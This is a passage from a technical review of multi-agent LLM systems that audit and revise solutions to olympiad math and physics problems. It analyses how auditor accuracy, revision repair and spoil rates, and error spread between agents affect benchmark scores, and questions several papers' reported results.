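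The paper does not specify how many times the whole procedure was run on each problem of the 2025 IMO. The procedure solved the same five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The paper gives this as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. In early experiments, Gemini received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, but used more computation.

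All three models failed on Problem 6, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number would work. Its proof depended on every tile lying entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right in another.

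Huang and Yang compare their results with baselines of 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. These come from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions. For each problem, MathArena had the model generate 32 solutions and choose the most promising one, which human graders then marked. This is a form of best-of-N with the model as selector, a stronger method than generating a single solution.

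The comparison still has weaknesses. The baselines appear to include partial credit, since 38.1% is 16 of the 42 available marks, while the pipeline's result counts only complete solutions. Human graders marked the baselines, but the main evidence Huang and Yang offer for the correctness of their five solutions is the published proofs. GPT-5 also came out after the olympiad, so its training data may include the problems. Huang and Yang argue that this would affect the baseline equally, but a loop that gives the model more chances could also make it more likely to reproduce a solution from its training data.

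A second test avoids some of these problems. MathArena ran the pipeline's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. This is good evidence that the loop improves proofs, but it does not show how Gemini would have done with the same amount of computing but no loop.

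### Returning to the weakest stage

In PhysicsMinions and the IMO pipeline, the auditors send back only the solution. The Critic in MAPS can also return the work to an earlier stage, such as the diagram's caption, with questions and suggestions. It scores each of the four stages, where a 5 means the stage withstands three counterfactual tests, such as changing a value by 10%, and a 2 means it contains structural contradictions.

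In the dipole example, the Critic gave the solution a 5 but the background knowledge a 3, the lowest of its four scores, so the work went back to the Scholar. The Critic had marked the notes down for using standard formulas without citing their source, so the Scholar added a derivation from the laws of electromagnetism. The original solution already had the correct formula for the field, so this round used extra calls without correcting an error.

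The loop ends only when the critic gives an answer full marks, and Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the number of rounds in their pseudocode, so a strict critic could keep it running indefinitely. In practice, the critic often seems to have been too lenient and ended the loop too soon. About 69% of the final answers on OlympiadBench were wrong, although the published rule means that each had received full marks.

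The loop still helped. Removing the Critic lowered the average score on OlympiadBench by about 7 points, to 24.09%, and cut MAPS's lead over GPT-4o alone from 9.7 points to 2.6. This was the smallest drop from removing any of the four agents Zhang and colleagues tested. The other drops may have been larger simply because the system can't work properly when one of those agents is missing.

### Auditing every message

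MASRubric checks each agent's message before other agents can build on it. Each criterion in its bank describes a common mistake, when it occurs and how to check for it. For example, when a problem involves costs partly covered by insurance, the auditor checks whether the solver applied the percentage to the total cost.

To build the bank, Wang and colleagues ran a multi-agent system on training problems with known answers. GPT-5.4 read the runs that ended in a wrong answer, looked for errors in each agent's work and wrote them up as general criteria. A second model removed duplicates. The bank for mathematics contains 2,000 criteria. Only this preparation requires reference answers, so the system can use the bank on new problems whose answers aren't known.

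When an agent writes a message, the software retrieves 20 criteria for similar situations, and the auditor keeps up to five that apply. The auditor checks the message against each one separately and should report a violation only if it can propose a specific correction that would change the final answer. If the message meets at least 60% of the criteria, it goes on to the other agents. Otherwise, the agent revises it using the auditor's explanations. After three unsuccessful revisions, the system withholds the message.

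One example problem is to find the perimeter of a shape made up of a regular nine-sided polygon, with sides 2 units long, and every point less than 1 unit from the polygon's edge. The shape's boundary has nine straight parts, with a total length of 18, joined by nine arcs of radius 1. Each arc turns through the polygon's external angle, 2π/9, so together the arcs make one full circle. The perimeter is therefore 18 + 2π, or about 24.3.

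The solver used the internal angle, 7π/9, and got 18 + 7π, or about 40.0. At the first audit, the message failed all five criteria, but most of the feedback was about another agent's idea that each corner was a quarter-circle, which the solver had already rejected. The solver revised its explanation but gave the same wrong answer.

At the second audit, the message met two of the five criteria, still below the threshold. The auditor identified the angle that was wrong, calculated the arcs correctly and supplied the answer 18 + 2π. The solver adopted it, and the third version met all five criteria. If the system had allowed only one revision, it would have withheld the message. The auditor's instructions also matter. Here the auditor in effect solved the problem, whereas auditors in PhysicsMinions and the IMO pipeline may only point out errors.

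Wang and colleagues tested MASRubric on nine mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B for the solvers and the auditor. MASRubric raised the average score of one multi-agent system from 50.86% to 53.69% but used 2.63 times as many tokens. Of 18,270 messages, 83.3% passed the first audit, 15.4% after revision, and 1.4% never passed. The table shows how the average changed with different settings.

| Setting | Average score |
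|---|---|
| No audit | 50.86% |
| Default: matched criteria, 60% threshold, up to three revisions | 53.69% |
| Up to one revision | 52.08% |
| Up to two revisions | 52.28% |
| Up to four revisions | 51.75% |
| 40% threshold | 51.27% |
| 100% threshold | 52.31% |
| Randomly chosen criteria | 51.65% |
| One general criterion for all mathematics | 52.35% |

With a threshold of 60%, a message can pass while violating two of its five criteria, even though each violation is supposed to be an error that changes the answer. A threshold of 100% did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the auditor objecting too readily. They suggest that a fourth revision can also lead to overcorrection.

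These explanations are reasonable, but most of the differences are small. The average gives every benchmark the same weight, and two of the nine contain only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on either of those raises the average by 0.37 points. Matched criteria scored 1.34 points higher than a single general one, which equals fewer than four such answers. It is clearer that auditing helped, since every audited version in the table scored higher than the unaudited system.

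## When auditing corrects answers and when it spoils them

An audit loop can improve a system's answers by holding back wrong ones and by prompting revisions that fix them. But auditors sometimes reject correct answers, and revisions sometimes spoil them, so whether a loop helps depends on how often each of these happens.

### What repeated passes buy

Suppose half of a solver's candidate answers are correct, and an auditor passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it passes 40 correct and 15 wrong, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct. If it audits those 55 again and its errors are independent of the first time, 32 correct and 4.5 wrong answers remain, and 88% are correct. With m passes, the share is

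pτᵐ / (pτᵐ + (1 − p)fᵐ),

which is Iyengar's limit for best-of-N with τ and f, the auditor's chances of passing a correct and a wrong candidate, raised to the power m.

However, only 64% of correct candidates survive two audit passes, and the system has to generate an average of 2.7 candidates for each one it accepts, up from 1.8 with a single pass.

If the auditor gives the same verdict every time it rereads an answer, a second pass adds nothing and accuracy stays at 73%. Real auditors probably fall between this case and fully independent verdicts. Suppose the auditor always passes 20% of the wrong answers because it can't detect their errors, and passes each of the others with a probability of 12.5%. It still passes 30% of wrong answers on a first reading (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125). If its false rejections are independent, 75% of accepted answers are correct after two passes, but only 72% after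 three. By then, almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones the auditor can't catch, while each extra pass still rejects a fifth of the remaining correct ones. This may be another reason PhysicsMinions did best with two passes.

### What revision does to accuracy

Let a be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it spoils a right one. One round of revision changes accuracy from p to

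p + (1 − p)a − pb.

If an auditor corrects 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and spoils 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1), a solver with 60% accuracy gains 12 percentage points and loses 6, so its accuracy rises to 66%. A solver with 90% accuracy gains 3 points and loses 9, so its accuracy falls to 84%.

If a and b stay constant, accuracy settles at a/(a + b), which is 75% in this example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves this for agents that revise their answers after reading each other's, and the same algebra applies to an audit loop. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by 1 − a − b, or 0.6 here, so the solver that starts at 60% reaches 66%, 69.6% and 71.8% over three rounds.

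*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the same relationship as a break-even rule. Revision helps only if the share of wrong answers it fixes (a) is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it spoils (b), where p is the solver's accuracy before revision. The multiplier is 3 for a solver with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. At 95%, a revision step that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. A revision loop that improved results with an older base model can therefore make them worse with a more accurate one.

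A good auditor limits the damage from revision by sending only some answers to be revised. Suppose a revision fixes 40% of the wrong answers it works on and spoils 30% of the right ones. If the system revises every answer in each round, accuracy settles at 57%. The auditor in the earlier example would send on 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so each round would fix 28% of all wrong answers (a = 0.28) and spoil 6% of all right ones (b = 0.06). Accuracy would then settle at 82%. PhysicsMinions loses some of this protection because its Introspector rewrites the solution at the start of every cycle, even after the solution has passed review.

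### Measured rates of repair and damage

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

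The table shows six combinations. The last column is a/(a + b), calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 87.6% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
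| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 71.5% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% |

Llama-3.1-70B fixed a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy because it started above its resting point. The formula has to fit these single rounds exactly because a and b were calculated from the same answers. The resting points are predictions about further rounds, which Zhang did not run.

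The largest gain in the table, for Llama-3.1-8B, may come partly from a second chance to produce an answer in the required form. The model's score of 17.4% looks too low to reflect its ability, since Reitich measured 71.8% on GSM8K for Llama 3.2, a model from the same family.

The wording of the request also affects how often models repair or spoil their answers. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions on BoolQ, some encouraging them to keep their answers and others encouraging them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and stronger pressure to switch added more spoiled answers than repaired ones. An auditor told to be very strict could have the same effect.

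Zhang then tried a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to request a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the gate. But a gate can block useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised, and stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on separate data.

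### What the revision model leaves out

The model treats a and b as constants, but they depend on what the reviser reads. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading a worked solution to each by Mistral, the weaker solver. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

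Extra material can make a reviser more likely to break a working answer. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Llama also received material that Mistral had written for the task, it broke 100. Systems that give a solver notes from several specialists run the same risk.

The rates also vary with the type of problem. In another of Reitich's experiments, Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after reading Llama's solution, and then passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to check and fix. Reitich measured the rates for each step on two samples of problems and used them to predict the final accuracy on a third. With one set of rates for all problems, actual accuracy was 12 points below the prediction for pairs of linear equations and 11 points below for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type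 cut these gaps to 2 and 6 points. Rates from a loop's early rounds may likewise not hold in later ones, since the errors that remain are likely to be the hardest to fix.

It may also be impossible to make a model correct more of its wrong answers without making it abandon more of its right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested whether a single tendency to change answers under pressure explains both behaviors. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used the same probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the probe did better than chance in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.59 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.41 to 0.49, no better than chance. This suggests that a reviser with little room to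 reason may become more or less willing to change any answer, right or wrong, while one with more room can treat the two differently.

### The dispute over self-correction

The 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one of its experiments, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its answers. Reitich points out that these totals don't show how good GPT-4 was at fixing errors. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. Because it had only nine errors to fix, spoiling ten right answers would have lowered the score even if it had fixed every error.

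The experimenters also had GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, and it fixed four of the nine. GPT-4 could sometimes repair an error, but it needed someone to do the auditor's job of identifying which answers to leave alone.

Newer models often check their work as they solve a problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't show that the check worked. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this more directly by inserting an error into a correct chain of reasoning and making the model continue from there. The models fixed the error without prompting in 27% of cases.

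The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. The three reasoning models in the table above gained between 6.5 and 11.2 points from reviewing their own answers. Huang and Yang's loop, which also has no outside feedback, greatly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the university mathematics competition, although it used far more computing. Self-review can still lower a score when a model has few errors to fix. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, then fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. About half of its first attempts had run out of tokens before the reasoning finished, so this result may understate what the model can do.

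Developers can also train models to correct themselves. Zhang describes two reinforcement learning methods from 2025. SCoRe trains a model to revise its answers over several turns, and S²R trains a model to verify its answers as well as revise them. This training changes a and b, so we can infer little about its effect from rates measured on models without it.

### When the solver and auditor share an error

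The calculation for repeated passes showed that the result depends heavily on errors the auditor can't see, which are more likely when the solver and auditor run on the same base model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each auditor read a problem and a solution and judged whether the solution was correct. The team compared how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

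Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. In the opening example it is 23 points (73 − 50). To check that the measure is useful, they had 12 solvers keep generating answers, up to ten, until one of 12 auditors accepted one. Solver-auditor pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

Gains from auditing were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from another model family. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker solvers did. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models to reason made them accept their own wrong answers more often, but also made them more useful as auditors of other families.

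Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check themselves while solving, so few errors remain for a second check to find. Similarity between the models also seems to matter, since the auditor accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

PhysicsMinions, MAPS, and Huang and Yang's pipeline all use the same base model as solver and auditor, which was the least useful pairing in Lu and colleagues' tests. But those tests measured only the auditor's verdicts. A bug report that makes the solver redo a step could help even if the auditor's verdicts are poor.

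Auditing helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about specialised facts. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check, whereas an auditor needs much the same knowledge as the solver to check an answer about specialised facts.

### An Inspector with testable verdicts

We can rarely measure exactly how good an auditor's verdicts are, because most scientific questions have no independent check. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. Its system designs constitutive models, which predict how a material resists being stretched, squeezed or sheared. A Creator agent writes the model as a small neural network in Python, and an Inspector agent reads the code and judges whether it obeys nine physical constraints. For instance, rotating the whole material must not change its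 stored energy, and undeformed material must store none. If the Inspector finds a violation, the Creator revises the code.

Separate programs, called validators, then test each constraint numerically at many deformations. Tacke and colleagues used them to count how many of the accepted models were valid. The same language model, either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.5, filled both roles.

| Set-up | Valid share of accepted models, Opus | Valid share of accepted models, Kimi |
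|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| With Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| With Inspector that can run the validators | 93% | 83% |

Tacke and colleagues conclude that two agents are better than one, but their evidence is weak for Opus. Of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected, 97% were valid. They describe this as desirable caution, but a rejected model was no more likely to be faulty than an accepted one.

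Revision can't explain much of the rise from 90% to 95% either. The Opus Inspectors rejected about 15% of the Creator's first proposals. If only 3% of the rejected proposals were invalid, fixing every one would raise the valid share by about half a point. The 3% is a rough estimate because the team found only one invalid model among the rejected ones it tested. The rise itself is about six models out of 120, which could be due to chance.

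The Kimi Inspector was more informative. Of the models it rejected, 63% were invalid, rising to 80% when it could run the validators. Access to the validators also raised the valid share of accepted models by 23 percentage points, far more than the Inspector's review alone had.

Tacke and colleagues told the Inspectors to run the validators only when unsure. Opus usually ran one or two, and sometimes skipped the one it needed because it was confident and wrong. Kimi ran either all of them or none. The team chose this rule to test the language models' understanding of physics. Someone who only wants valid models should run every validator every time.

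### Opinions and executed checks

An auditor that can consult the evidence does much less damage than one that works from the text alone. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) measured this for speech recognition. When models corrected their own transcripts without listening to the recording, they introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the error-free drafts in three collections. With the audio, they did so in 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. One model without audio changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The models with audio also fixed fewer errors, because they changed less overall, but the damage fell more than the number of fixes did. The critic in MAPS never sees the diagram, so it is in a similar position to the models without audio.

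Checks that run something, such as the validators, add evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but each covers only part of what can go wrong.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| A model's opinion | Whether an argument seems sound, in any subject | Errors that the auditor would make too |
| Running code against tests | Whether a program gives the expected outputs | Faults in cases that the tests leave out |
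| A simulator or numerical test | Whether a result holds under the conditions tried | Failures under other conditions, or effects missing from the simulation |
| A dimensional calculation | Whether the units agree | A missing factor of 2, or a wrong value in the right unit |
| A proof checker | Whether every formal step follows | A formal statement that differs from the original problem |

A numerical test can prove that a model violates a constraint, but a pass only means that the test found no violation at the points it tried. Each test also checks only the property it was written for. For example, Opus's best valid model for brain tissue passed the validators' checks on all nine constraints but accounted for only 45% of the variation in the measurements under tension.

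Executed checks can all miss an error made before the calculation. In the spring problem, a simulation would confirm the wrong period calculated from the misread graph, and a proof checker would accept the derivation.

Checking the final answer against a reference has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the model's reasoning. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical model that was right 95% of the time although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect, so an auditor that checked only the answers would have rated it highly.

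### How one error spreads through a team

So far the errors have belonged to a single answer. In a team, agents also pass them on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in a team of agents and tracked how many went on to state it or rely on it. They describe the spread with two numbers. In each round, β is the chance that an agent holding the false claim passes it to an agent that reads its output, and δ is the chance that an agent holding it drops it. An agent that reads messages from k others, all of whom hold the claim, adopts it with probability

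1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

The table shows the values that fitted their experiments best.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In the decentralised arrangement, a single message is less persuasive, but agents receive the claim from several others. Two messages raise the chance of adoption from 37% to 60%. In the centralised arrangement, the manager can pass an error it receives to all the other agents.

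The most worrying result is that the values of δ are close to zero. They play the same role as a in the revision model, the chance that an error gets fixed. An agent that often catches its own mistakes seems much less likely to question a claim from another agent. The errors were planted, so natural ones may spread differently, but the resting point a/(a + b) is probably too high for errors that arrive in messages.

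A single β for the whole team also hides differences between agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responds to errors in its input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcomes directly. Such measurements could help designers decide where to put an auditor, since some agents pass errors on and others correct them.

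### False consensus in medical teams

When an error spreads among agents, their agreement can look like confirmation. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in six systems that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. The systems worked through 14,400 cases involving medical questions and images while a separate auditor recorded ten kinds of failure without interfering.

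In 16.6% of cases, an agent made an observation that the text or image did not support. These errors usually appeared at the first reading and often survived, because later agents built on that reading instead of returning to the source. In one case, an agent mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the agents then took up the idea that the picture showed an operation.

Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.4% of cases. In 28.8% of cases, the final decision gave extra weight to an agent because of its role. Such weighting rose from 35.3% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 68.8% at the third. In 5.1% of cases, an incorrect consensus overruled a correct minority.

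The 98.4% is not an error rate, because a repeated view may be correct. But it does make agreement after a discussion little better as evidence for an answer than agreement before it. The same is true of agreement from an auditor that has read the solver's reasoning and earlier auditors' comments. Its verdict is not an independent check, so the rise from 73% to 88% in the opening example would not apply.

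The auditor in this study was a language model, so Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts review 400 of its verdicts, half of them reports of a failure. The experts disagreed with 48 of the 200 reports and with 6 of the 200 verdicts that found no failure. If those proportions held for every kind of failure, the true rate of repeated views would be about 75%, rather than the 98.4% the auditor reported. For rare failures, missed cases would be the larger problem. The auditor reported that a correct minority was overruled in 5.1% of cases. If 3% of its verdicts that found no such failure were wrong, it would have missed roughly two in five of the cases where this happened.

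## Scores compared with the same model working alone

An audit can lower a score as well as raise it, so experiments are needed to show whether the full system helps. The most informative experiment runs the base model alone and the full system on the same problems, repeats every run several times, and uses the same grader for both. Published comparisons vary widely in how closely they meet this standard.

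| System | Base model | Compared with | Marking | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicsMinions | Four models, tested separately | The same model alone, and three other methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of 3 |
| PhysicsMinions with P1-VL | P1-VL | P1-VL alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of 8 |
| MAPS | GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone, with and without chain of thought | Accuracy | One figure, no spread |
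| SciAgent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human medallists | A language model, with experts checking its marks | One figure, no spread |

In all of these comparisons, the single model gets less computing than the system, so a higher score for the system could come from its extra calls.

### PhysicsMinions on seven olympiad papers

Yu and colleagues used the theory problems from seven 2025 competitions. Four of the competitions are the International, Asian, European and Nordic-Baltic physics olympiads. PanPhO and PanMechanics are contests for schools in and around China's Pearl River Delta, and F=MA is a multiple-choice mechanics test from the United States. The table shows the scores of two base models, alone and with the agents.

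| Paper | Full marks | Gold medal | Intern-S1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 29.4 | 19.7 | 15.9 → 20.8 | 20.2 → 21.5 |
| Asian | 30 | 23.3 | 21.7 → 25.2 | 27.4 → 28.0 |
| European | 29 | 16.5 | 9.0 → 10.1 | 13.2 → 16.5 |
| Nordic-Baltic | 43.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 → 28.9 | 29.0 → 33.3 |
| PanPhO | 100 | 41.5 | 41.1 → 46.8 | 44.6 → 57.8 |
| PanMechanics | 100 | 52.0 | 60.4 → 68.7 | 60.5 → 72.0 |
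| F=MA | 25 | 15.0 | 18.4 → 22.7 | 17.8 → 24.0 |
| Gold medals | | | 2 → 6 | 6 → 7 |

The other two base models, InternVL3.5-241B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also scored higher with the agents on every paper, so scores rose in all 28 comparisons. Each average comes from only three runs, so that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

The medal counts make the improvement look larger than it is. Intern-S1 alone missed gold on PanPhO by 0.4 marks out of 100. With the agents, it won gold on the Nordic-Baltic paper by 0.3 marks out of 43.5. Adding the agents raised Intern-S1's scores by 10 to 15 percentage points in mechanics, thermodynamics, optics and modern physics, but its score in electromagnetism stayed at 64%.

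The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is closely related to one of the models it marked. If its marks are biased towards Gemini's style, the bias would apply both with and without the agents, so it can't easily explain the difference between the two. The format of the solutions is a bigger concern. PhysicsMinions writes out every equation, and the marking gives partial credit for steps, so the same physics could earn more marks because more of it is written down. F=MA has 25 multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for generous marking. All four models still gained between 4.3 and 7.0 marks on it, so most of the improvement there must be real.

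### Other uses of the same model

Yu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using extra computation with Intern-S1. Best of 3 keeps whichever of three attempts gets the highest exam mark, and Self-Refine has the model revise its own answers three times. The table shows how many marks these methods and PhysicsMinions added to Intern-S1's score alone.

| Paper | Best of 3 | Self-Refine | PhysicsMinions |
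|---|---|---|---|
| International | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.9 |
| Asian | +1.2 | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| European | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Nordic-Baltic | +2.2 | +5.4 | +5.9 |
| PanPhO | +4.9 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| PanMechanics | +8.1 | −1.4 | +8.3 |
| F=MA | +2.6 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Gold medals | +1 | +1 | +4 |

Best of 3 came within one mark of PhysicsMinions on three papers, including PanMechanics, where it scored 68.5 against 68.7. It had the unfair advantage of using the marks to choose an attempt, but it also used much less computation than PhysicsMinions, which makes seven or more calls per problem. On the International paper, best of 3 was still 4.2 marks behind, so choosing among three whole attempts can't account for the agents' gain there.

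Self-Refine did nearly as well as PhysicsMinions on the Asian and Nordic-Baltic exams, and missed a fourth gold medal by 0.2 marks. But it scored lower than Intern-S1 alone on PanPhO and PanMechanics. It revises every answer a fixed number of times, which may have made some correct answers wrong. PhysicsMinions stops when a solution meets its acceptance rule, which may be why it never scored below the base model.

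### What the Pass@32 score counts

PhysicsMinions' score of 26.8 marks at Pass@32 is calculated differently from the 20.8 in the table. Pass@32 takes the best answer to each question from 32 attempts and adds up the marks, so the total can be higher than that of any single attempt. For example, if a system takes a two-question exam three times and gets 9 and 2 marks, then 3 and 8, then 6 and 7, its average total is 11.7 and its best total is 13, but its Pass@3 score is 9 + 8 = 17.

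The 26.8 is therefore not necessarily the score of any single run. Yu and colleagues rank it against contestants who took the exam once, and compare it with the best single-model score, an average of 22.7.

The single model also scores higher when counted this way. Yu and colleagues report that Intern-S1 rises from silver to gold at Pass@4. This must refer to the model without the agents, since the full system already averaged a gold-medal score. Intern-S1's best exam paper out of three had scored only 16.6 marks, about three short of gold. Much of the improvement probably comes from choosing the best answer to each problem instead of the best whole paper.

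### MAPS and GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues compared MAPS with GPT-4o alone on three benchmarks. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Set-up | MathVista | EMMA | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 33.7% | 21.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 63.8% | 35.3% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| MAPS | 79.8% | 58.0% | 31.1% | 56.3% |

The gain of about 17 points is much larger than the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning, but it may not carry over to other base models. On EMMA's 100 physics questions, MAPS raised GPT-4o's score from 38% to 71%, but Zhang and colleagues report improvements of only 12.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 4.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same subject.

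Zhang and colleagues' claim that MAPS beats human experts by 3.58 points overall is also doubtful. It relies on a human average of 64.5% on EMMA, but the human scores they list for EMMA's three subjects (75%, 64.5% and 86%) average 75.2%. Correcting this raises the overall human score to 56.3%, the same as that of MAPS.

Three of the six baseline models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and LLaVA-OneVision, each answered exactly as many of the 1,262 OlympiadBench questions correctly with chain of thought as without it, although their scores on the individual parts changed. One such match could happen by chance, but three in six models are hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's totals don't have this problem.

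Removing any one module lowered the OlympiadBench score.

| Version of MAPS | OlympiadBench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.1% | |
| Without Critic | 24.1% | −7.1 |
| Without Aligner | 20.3% | −10.9 |
| Without Scholar | 19.7% | −11.5 |
| Without Interpreter | 15.1% | −16.1 |

Three of the four reduced versions did worse than GPT-4o alone, which scored 21.5%, so a pipeline with a stage missing can fall below the model by itself. The four versions' drops from the full system's score add up to 45.5 points, but the full system scored only 9.7 points above GPT-4o, so the drops do not measure how much each module contributes.

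### SciAgent and human medallists

Li and colleagues report SciAgent's scores beside those of gold medallists or, for the university mathematics competition (IMC), winners of its top prize.

| Competition | SciAgent | Average top medallist | Best medallist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 36 of 42 | 35.9 | 42 |
| IMC 2025 | 100 of 100 | 89.1 | 100 |
| IPhO 2025, theory | 25.0 of 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
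| IPhO 2024, theory | 27.6 of 30 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| Chinese Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 264 of 320 | not given | 199 |

These results are strong, but they compare the system with people, so they don't show what the agents add to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues' only direct comparison with the model working alone is in an appendix, on the half-point question about the uncertainty principle described earlier.

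Other tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro partly fill this gap. *P1-VL* reports that the model alone averaged 22.7 marks on the 2025 IPhO theory problems and 25.9 on the 2024 ones. SciAgent scored 2.3 and 1.7 marks more, although the first difference shrinks to 1.5 if SciAgent's part marks are added correctly. Differences this small are only a rough guide, because the graders were different and the single model's papers omitted questions worth at most a few marks.

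The Coordinator may contribute little to SciAgent's scores. Li and colleagues based some of the Workers on published code, including the code for Huang and Yang's proof pipeline and for Physics Supernova. Huang and Yang's pipeline had also solved five of the six IMO problems, and it scored 94.5% on the same university competition. Physics Supernova had averaged 23.5 on the 2025 IPhO. Separate systems could thus already achieve most of SciAgent's performance without anything to route problems between them.

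In SciAgent, a language model marked each solution against the official answer and marking scheme, and experts then checked the marks. This is more careful than having a model do the marking alone. But the experts reviewed proposed marks rather than marking from scratch, which may have inclined them to agree.

### What happens as the base model improves

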